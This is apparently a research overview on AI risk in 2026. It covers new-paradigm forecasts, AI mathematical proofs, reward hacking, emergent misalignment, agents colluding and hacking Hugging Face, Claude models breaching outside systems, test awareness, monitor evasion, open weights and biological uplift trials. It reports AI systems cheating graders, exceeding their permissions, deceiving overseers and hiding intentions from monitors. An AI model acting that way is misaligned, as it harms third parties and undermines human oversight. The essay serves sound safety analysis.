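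In the same exchange, Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were decent players until a new approach overtook them. His critic pointed out that this comparison suggests a different future from the one Byrnes describes. Language models would already be doing a large share of human work when the new approach arrived, and the new approach would use vast computing resources over a year or two. The self-play programs are also a less extreme case than Byrnes implies, since by the critic's estimate they needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human. A large company could manage that increase quickly, but on a single GPU it could turn months of training into decades.

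One reader put the chance of the extreme version at about 3%. In that version, a team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to his forecast. The same reader thought the huge investment in AI favored gradual progress by a factor of about two, because people who expected gradual progress had predicted the investment and Yudkowsky had not. That seems about right. A factor of two would hardly change the mind of someone who was already confident, and stronger evidence either way is hard to find because there would be so few visible signs before the extreme version happened.

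### Language models and the ceiling in mathematics

Events in 2026 provided a good test of whether imitation limits language models to existing human knowledge. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had found a new result about prime numbers along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved", but a proof of it followed three months later.

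The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the primes are spread out. Mathematicians had long known that the relevant zeros lie within 1/2 of a particular line, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions that AI had already lowered this limit from 1/2 to 3/8. Even so, the evening before the announcement, someone at dinner asked him whether a proof was still several years away.

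On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after volunteers had confirmed that the code proved the right statement and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

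The proof used both existing knowledge and new ideas. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Remembering so much human work clearly helped, but no human had combined that work into a proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of the proof's "new ideas". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics.

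Alpöge, a human expert, guided Claude for months and by his own account chose the basic strategy, though Claude far outpaced him near the end. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is a cleaner test of what a model can do alone. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, and most experts believed that the time needed by even the best method would also grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI showed that it doesn't have to. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

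If the ceiling means that language models can't make important new discoveries, these results refute it. Byrnes had already moved to a narrower claim. In a February 2026 interview, he said that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would have underestimated how much language models could do. He had also stopped predicting that they would plateau, because a chess program can keep getting better at chess without learning to do anything else.

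Byrnes's narrower claim was that language models can't keep building on their own discoveries. A person's brain changes as they learn, whereas a model in use normally has fixed weights and can hold new ideas only in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Byrnes accepted that a model might come up with a new mathematical concept, but he didn't think it could spend months developing the concept into a field. He said that millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years would not invent science and technology as humans did.

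He also thought that reinforcement learning had added little to what models learn by imitation. He cited a finding that when a model trained by reinforcement learning solves a problem on the first attempt, the same model before that training can usually solve it within a thousand attempts. He counted this as about ten bits of improvement, since 2^10 is 1,024. But such gains can multiply over a long project. If a project required solving ten such problems in a row, each on the first attempt, a thousandfold gain on each would make success up to 10^30 times more likely.

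The mathematical results don't settle whether Byrnes is right about building on discoveries. A human kept the Riemann project going from month to month, and the 3-SAT algorithm is a single discovery rather than a new field. Models can also use Lean to check whether a proof is correct, but no comparable tool exists for business plans. Byrnes says, for example, that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. But he now has to explain why systems that can surpass the best human mathematicians on some problems couldn't learn to do this too, and his answer depends on a limit that developers are trying hard to remove.

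The same results make another part of Byrnes's argument more plausible, because experts overlooked the very important 3-SAT algorithm for decades, and most of them had believed that it couldn't exist. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Byrnes imagines the discovery of the brain's algorithm going the same way. His own example, the Riemann hypothesis, has supported him less well so far, because its proof is far from simple. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary.

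The models that made these discoveries belonged to two of the companies with the most compute, so a large company's AI might find the next learning algorithm before a small group does. Byrnes expects language models to be useful research tools, like search engines, but not to discover the algorithm themselves. That is harder to believe after October 2026. However, a learning algorithm is harder to test than a proof, and models were still poor at inventing training methods in Epoch AI's experiment.

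### How long would a new paradigm take?

Some sceptics about AI risk agree with Byrnes that language models are the wrong approach, but they conclude that dangerous AI must be far away. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance that it ends within the next t years is

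t / (T + t)

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. Many people who expect language models to be enough for human-level AI think it will take about that long anyway.

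The rule is crude. It depends on which advances count as paradigms, and the next one might not be enough for human-level AI. Alexander's list also contains a 43-year gap between the multi-layer neural network in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1977 would have put only a 23% chance on the next paradigm taking at least 33 more years, which is how long it took. But his conclusion is modest, and a sceptic would need a positive reason to be confident that the next advance is decades away.

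Alexander adds that the next paradigm could spread faster than the last. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a company willing to bet on a new idea could quickly train a very large model with it. He also expects companies to stay with language models as long as scaling works. If scaling stopped working, they would try the alternatives they already had and continue from roughly the same level of capability.

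Alexander and Byrnes agree that a new paradigm could arrive within a decade, but they disagree about whether scaling would remain the source of danger. In Alexander's scenario, the largest companies adopt the new paradigm and keep scaling, whereas Byrnes thinks a small group could use it to reach superintelligence without a large training run. The supply of chips would still affect how much harm followed. Byrnes expects that by the time human-level AI exists, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of it. Companies will have bought many of those chips to train and run language models, so past scaling will have made the discovery more dangerous even if it needs only one GPU.

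## Does danger depend on how a model is trained more than on how capable it is?

Two equally capable models can behave very differently if their developers trained them differently. On the flawed-training account, a catastrophe is most likely to come from a model that picked up harmful aims in training, even though its developers could have built an equally capable model without them. This challenges the scaling account's second link, from capability to catastrophe, because the outcome would depend on decisions that have little to do with the size of a training run. Much better evidence became available in 2026, some of it from incidents in which models broke into real companies' computer systems while developers were testing them.

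### How a faulty grader teaches a bad habit

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a high score, and graders sometimes give fake successes high scores. Suppose a model attempts a programming task 1,000 times, and the grader only checks whether the finished program passes some tests. The model solves the problem in 20 attempts, and in five others it writes a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. All 25 attempts earn the same reward, so a fifth of what training strengthens is cheating. If a mistake in the setup makes the task impossible, training can strengthen only the cheating.

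Developers have known about reward hacking since at least 2016, when OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a racing program that circled endlessly to collect points. That program learned a trick that worked in one game, but a language model trained in thousands of different environments could learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. This strategy earns reward in every environment, including those with no flaw to exploit.

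OpenAI calls this reward-seeking and reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason about what the grader will reward without special prompting. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a LessWrong post, thinks reward-centred motives currently outweigh differences in how companies train their models' characters. If that is right, the problem comes from the training method rather than one company's carelessness.

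Pretraining probably carries less of this danger, since a model that imitates human writing tends to pick up roughly human aims. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning could undo this effect. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, whether or not a person would do the same, as it did for the game-playing program AlphaZero.

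### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one harmful thing can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, they fine-tuned several models on examples of an assistant writing code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code and also began giving toxic and harmful answers to general questions. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese coding model.

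The team also tried two harmless sets of examples, secure code and insecure code presented as educational, and neither had this effect. The educational set is the more informative comparison because it also contained insecure code but implied something different about the assistant. Someone who writes a vulnerable program for a security lesson is being helpful, unlike someone who slips a vulnerability into a customer's program. A plausible interpretation is that the models learned what sort of assistant they were supposed to be and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

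No company deliberately trains its main model to sabotage customers, so the practical question is whether ordinary reinforcement learning can accidentally produce similar behavior. Anthropic raised this possibility in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Qi, Wright and colleagues tested it more directly in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026). They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, on 80 of the company's real training environments in which they knew a model could cheat.

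The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also escaped from its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), stole login credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

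A difference in general capability is an unlikely explanation, since the two versions share the same pretraining. Anthropic's production models have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and the ones the company put through the same simulations did not misbehave to the same degree. This suggests that the amount of reinforcement learning alone, though a more plausible explanation, might not account for the result either. The experiment measured what Hacker-Opus was willing to attempt, not what it could have achieved, because another language model simulated the results of every action. The 80 environments also presented the problem in a more concentrated form than normal training does.

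Hacker-Opus's aims were narrow. The model seemed well behaved when a test had no obvious grader, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it aimed to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond its current task. This makes it very different from the system that MIRI fears, which would pursue its goal by taking over the world. But because its aims were so narrow, normal alignment tests revealed very little wrong with it, and a developer who relied on them could have released it.

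Qi and colleagues mention "inoculation prompting" as one partial remedy. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this task. This doesn't stop the cheating, but it gives the model less reason to conclude that it is the sort of assistant that cheats. The idea is similar to Betley and colleagues' educational examples.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents behaved much like Hacker-Opus, but outside a simulation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened.

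OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the target programs. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had impossible tasks and began working together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

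The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would read a record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a real company to get around a check that OpenAI was not running.

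This fits the flawed-training account well, since the agents prioritized a passing score far above doing the task. But METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI withheld some details of the research model's training. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they helped each other so readily. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

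The attack was an extreme case of behavior METR had already seen. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

### What training had to do with the Claude incidents

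Anthropic has published more about the training behind its own incidents. It describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

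Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, it continued to attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and that it was reckless about possible harm.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes misaligned behavior partly to the company's training environments. Environments that a model can cheat in, or can't solve without cheating, are "disproportionately large contributors". In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. In April, the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged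 more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The company's own reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause, and its later assessment makes it harder to believe that graders directly rewarded the bad behaviour. Anthropic found biased reasoning in training records, but it did not become more common as training went on, which it should have if graders had been rewarding it directly. The investigation found no single root cause. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning, so training helped fix the problem, although nobody has shown that training caused it.

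In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement within one company in a short time, but it's hard to know what it means for real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

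### Do failures become more coherent as models grow?

A model that fails in a different way each time is less likely to take over anything than one that reliably pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

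error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence".

For example, on a programming task with a single test, where a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, a model that passes in 40% of its attempts has an average squared error of 0.6. Its average score of 0.4 is 0.6 short of the target of 1, so bias² is 0.36, and the remaining 0.24 is variance. Its error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.6, or 40%. A model that fails every time has an error-incoherence of zero, because its score never varies.

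Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In all settings, the models' failures became less coherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this, but even on a single question, attempts with unusually long reasoning were less consistent than short ones and about equally accurate.

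Model size had mixed effects. Among the Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error).

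Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would make takeover less of a concern, but industrial accidents can also kill many people. Averaging several attempts would help with some tasks, because the average of ten independent answers has a tenth of the variance of one. But averaging can't help once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

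The measure doesn't distinguish harmful goals from ignorance, because bias includes both. A model that always fails because it doesn't know the answer counts as perfectly coherent. A more serious limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tasks had no meaningful flaw in the reward. They worry that where the reward is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more accurately.

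The attack on Hugging Face looks like an example. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. If we count joining as the error and take the rate as exactly 90%, bias² is 0.81, variance is 0.09 and error-incoherence is 10%. This is a single incident, and the agents were encouraging each other, so their decisions weren't independent. Still, most of them did the same wrong thing for the same reason, and some worked at it for days.

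### Awareness of being tested

Some worrying behaviour seems to develop as models become more capable, even when they rarely cheat in training. This is the strongest evidence that bad graders are not the only cause. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examined o3 during the part of its reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. Over this training, the share of attempts at alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

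They also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, reasoning about how someone will score or monitor the task, not just about the task itself. Metagaming increased even in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also began searching its surroundings for the grader it assumed was there. In one test, the model talked more about evaluation over training when the researchers told it that scoring too high would block its release, but not when a low score would block it.

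Unlike Hacker-Opus, o3 rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this period, and the researchers found no sign of the malicious character that emergent misalignment can produce. In a test of whether the model would lie to a safety board, its rate of misaligned actions was high throughout and ended about where it started. So the model became more aware of graders, but its behavior didn't clearly get better or worse.

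The experiment can't show whether this comes from capability or from training. Greater capability could explain it, since a model that understands its situation better will notice when somebody is testing it. But the same training that made o3 more capable also rewarded it for satisfying graders, and thinking about a grader helps a model satisfy it, even if the grader is perfect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need equally capable models that had very different amounts of reinforcement learning.

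When a model can detect that it is being tested, it is also harder to tell whether safety training has worked. In a test where o3 had an incentive to falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% late in its reinforcement learning to 0.7% in the released model. Written metagaming, such as reasoning about the grader, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

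### Is GPT-6 Astra better behaved?

GPT-6 Astra is the most important test of whether stronger models are more dangerous, and the evidence about it conflicts. It never exceeded its permissions in an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol often did. If the result holds up, OpenAI removed a serious fault while making the model more capable, which suggests that danger depends more on training than on capability.

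*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, argues that a test OpenAI uses as evidence was contrived and easy to recognise as a test. OpenAI planted an illegitimate way to pass some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Astra never tried to use it, but in at least half of its attempts at the tasks it reasoned about how it would be graded. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol did, even though Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently, thought this made its own results less informative.

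OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions than Sol, its less capable predecessor. But Astra could sometimes hide its intentions from programs that monitor its chain of thought when researchers instructed it to. Astra may well be better behaved, but good test results are weaker evidence of this than they would have been for Sol.

### Building AI that doesn't act

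If training is the main source of danger, developers have a reason not to train AI to pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, contains the best-known proposal for an alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that could account for the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

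Such a system could help researchers understand a disease or predict an experiment's result. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the agent would go ahead only if that probability was below some limit. Because the Scientist AI would have no goals of its own, it would have no reason to help the agent get around the rules.

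Hägele and colleagues point out that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act like optimisers. A developer who stopped after pretraining would already have a system that mostly predicts. But it would still imitate the people in its training data, including those who lie or scheme, so it wouldn't be the honest forecaster that Bengio and colleagues propose.

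The most obvious objection is commercial. Customers want AI that finishes work for them, and a company that sold only forecasts would probably lose to one that sold agents. Reinforcement learning has also produced some of the largest recent gains, including much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. A system that doesn't act might keep some of those gains, such as those in mathematics, because solving a problem doesn't require doing anything in the world, but it would probably lose the gains in running long projects.

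Another difficulty is that a good forecaster is easy to turn into an agent. Somebody could write a short program that repeatedly asks the forecaster which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then takes that action. The combined system would act as though it had aims, even though the forecaster has none. The proposal might therefore protect against accidental misalignment but do little about a careless or malicious user.

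A Scientist AI that supervises an agent must also be one that the agent can't mislead. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, the ones that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A Scientist AI would ideally judge the action from the evidence and ignore the agent's account of it. But it might still have to understand the situation about as well as the agent does. In that case, developers would have to build a very capable system without the training that currently makes systems so capable.

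Most developers have chosen the less drastic option of continuing to train agents while repairing the graders. This has probably helped, judging by Anthropic's newer models. But Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to eliminate as models get smarter, so developers may have to keep improving their graders just to prevent the problem from getting worse.

### Do training and capability add or multiply?

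For harm that comes from a model's own aims, training and capability mostly multiply. A simple way to write this is

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of a harmful act per task × damage per harmful act

Training mainly affects the chance of a harmful act, while capability mainly affects the damage. A badly trained model therefore poses little danger if it is too weak to do much damage. OpenAI's racing program completely failed to do what its developers intended, but the worst it could do was lose a boat race. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a similar fault, pursuing a score at the expense of the task, but they could also write software, break into servers and organise hundreds of helpers. The runs in the Claude incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A model that lost track of its task after 20 minutes could have been just as reckless without getting very far.

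Expected harm also depends on the chance of a harmful act multiplied by the damage it does, so greater capability can cancel out better training. Cutting harmful actions from 80% of simulated cases to 30% reduces expected harm by a factor of about 2.7. If the next model could do three times as much damage with each harmful act, expected harm would be slightly higher than before (0.3 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 × 1). Wider use would have the same effect. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, partly with Claude's help, and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. Such acts are therefore rare, but companies run their models so often that they can still happen several times a year.

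However, capability probably affects the chance of a harmful act as well as the damage it does. In the programming example, five of the 1,000 attempts cheated successfully. A weaker model might never have thought of the trick, and then training would have had no cheating to reward. The same faulty grader can therefore lead a stronger model to learn worse behaviour. But a stronger model can also solve more tasks honestly, and it may better understand what its developers want. The results for Astra don't show which effect is larger, because its best scores come from tests it may have recognised.

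Training seems to explain most of the difference in danger between models of roughly the same ability, such as Hacker-Opus and the version it started from. Capability explains why the same kind of fault was a curiosity in 2016 but led to a criminal-scale intrusion ten years later. A flaw in training is therefore most dangerous at the companies with the strongest models. These companies are also under the most pressure to produce new training environments quickly, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic was making environments faster than it could check them.

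## Can small, specialised or copied models enable mass harm?

Most people who might want to cause mass harm could never pay for a large training run, but they may not need one. The cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling, companies release or copy strong models, and some scientific models are useful with little compute. Copying currently spreads capability fastest, but it is much less clear whether it spreads enough capability to make a catastrophe possible. Most of the evidence concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, considers these especially dangerous in the near term, partly because AI can do so much of the relevant work in software.

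### How capability spreads as costs fall

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that more efficient training has two effects. The access effect lets more people train a model of a given quality. The performance effect lets everyone, including the companies already ahead, train a better model for the same money. The largest developers therefore still reach new capabilities first, and others reach them later.

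Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and each year better methods halve the compute needed to reach it. A large developer can afford 10^26 FLOP, a medium-sized company 10^25 and a small group 10^23, and these budgets stay the same.

| Years since the first model | Compute needed for the capability | Who can now train such a model | What the large developer's run would have taken with the original methods |
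|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | Large developer | 10^26 FLOP |
| 3.3 | 10^25 FLOP | Medium-sized company too | 10^27 FLOP |
| 10 | 10^23 FLOP | Small group too | 10^29 FLOP |

The small group waits ten years, and the large developer is still 1,000 times ahead then. In reality, chips also get cheaper. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, roughly the trend Pilz and colleagues cite, the wait falls to less than seven years. If efficiency also triples each year instead of doubling, as in Alexander's figures, the wait is less than five. Large developers have also kept increasing their budgets, which widens their lead but doesn't lengthen the small group's wait.

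Costs have fallen this quickly in some cases. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a capability score of 126 and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, a score of 146. DeepSeek-V3.2 took about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4. But it still took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost millions of dollars, so a small group couldn't have trained it from scratch.

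An attacker doesn't need the best model, so a lead of 1,000 times is only partly reassuring. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is no more useful for a particular task. If a harmful task has a low ceiling, everyone whose model reaches it is equally dangerous, and the leader's advantage matters only if it helps with defence.

### Open weights and distillation

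The calculation above assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. But anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Somebody else has already trained it, so the user needs only enough compute to run it.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer loses all of these options once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works against ordinary users, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

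Distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's answers, can copy abilities even when the teacher's weights are secret. It takes less compute than ordinary reinforcement learning because the student, like a model in pretraining, gets a correction at every token. The copy is imperfect because the student learns only from the teacher's answers and may be too small to learn everything in them. The teacher's developer can try to block suspicious accounts, although MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude suggest that this is difficult.

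Together these methods have made the delay much shorter than the worked example suggests. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for two leading Chinese models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, in October. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics chip matched the leading models' performance within a year.

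These delays measure how long it takes a well-funded company to catch up and release its model's weights. Nobody knows how much of that catching up comes from distillation rather than the companies' own research. If distillation matters a lot, open-weight models would improve more slowly whenever the leading companies stopped releasing better models or got better at protecting them. In either case, large developers would still reach new capabilities first, as Pilz and colleagues claim, but by months instead of years.

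### Biological models that need little compute

Some scientific models are an exception to the rule that the largest developers reach new capabilities first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. A single modern data-centre chip could do that much arithmetic in a little over a day at peak speed. GPT-3, from the same year, took about 1,000 times more compute to train. AlphaFold is very useful for medicine, but Pilz and colleagues worry that similar design tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

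Epoch AI has collected 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024. Among those whose training compute it could estimate, the range was 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and the top figure is almost 1,000 times smaller than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The largest protein language models, which learn from biological sequences much as chatbots learn from text, use about ten times more compute than the largest models built to predict particular protein properties. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that this may be especially true of the abilities relevant to misuse.

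If that is right, the scaling account is a poor guide to this kind of danger. A new collection of laboratory measurements could matter more than a new data centre, and the important advance could come from a university. Universities already produce most of the publicly documented models. A 2023 US executive order took some account of this. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes the order's reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. AlphaFold used a thousandth of that amount.

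Safeguards are also rare. Epoch AI found them documented in only 1.4% of models other than leading language models. Some developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of training, but if they release the model's weights, someone else can train it on the missing data.

So far, though, these tools are less powerful than the worry about them implies. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses and to handle cases very different from their training data. Tools built for one purpose still beat them on specific tasks. A 2026 paper in *Science* described using a genome model to design working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) compares this to training a language model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the first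 line and then admiring the poem it writes. On this reading, the model produced variations on a virus that was well covered in its training data, which is far from inventing a new one, though eukaryote would still like researchers to stop this work.

A specialised model also does little for someone with no training. It might predict which change to a protein would have a given effect, but the user has to know what to ask for and then make the protein in a laboratory. A general language model could help with both, so the two kinds of model may be more dangerous together.

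### Does AI help novices in a laboratory?

Language models answer biology questions very well. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Researchers run "uplift" trials to test whether this helps non-experts, comparing novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet.

AI helps novices a lot on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and sometimes did better than experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the study's sample as 57 people.

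The largest laboratory trial had a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

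With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They estimated from all the tasks combined that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from those models, but not against a modest one.

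Two earlier laboratory trials were too small to add much. One had eight participants and found no evidence of a benefit, and the other had ten and found a trend in favour of AI.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the conversations and notebooks of participants in the large trial and found that the language models had often given bad advice. On one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got through the planning stage, which they did entirely on a computer, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The bad advice complicates the natural interpretation of the trial, which is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing something and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated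 YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits that interpretation well.

Seventeen people with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill mattered. But better models can remove the barrier of bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models would be far more informative than arguing further about the old one. The new trial should also include people with some training. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

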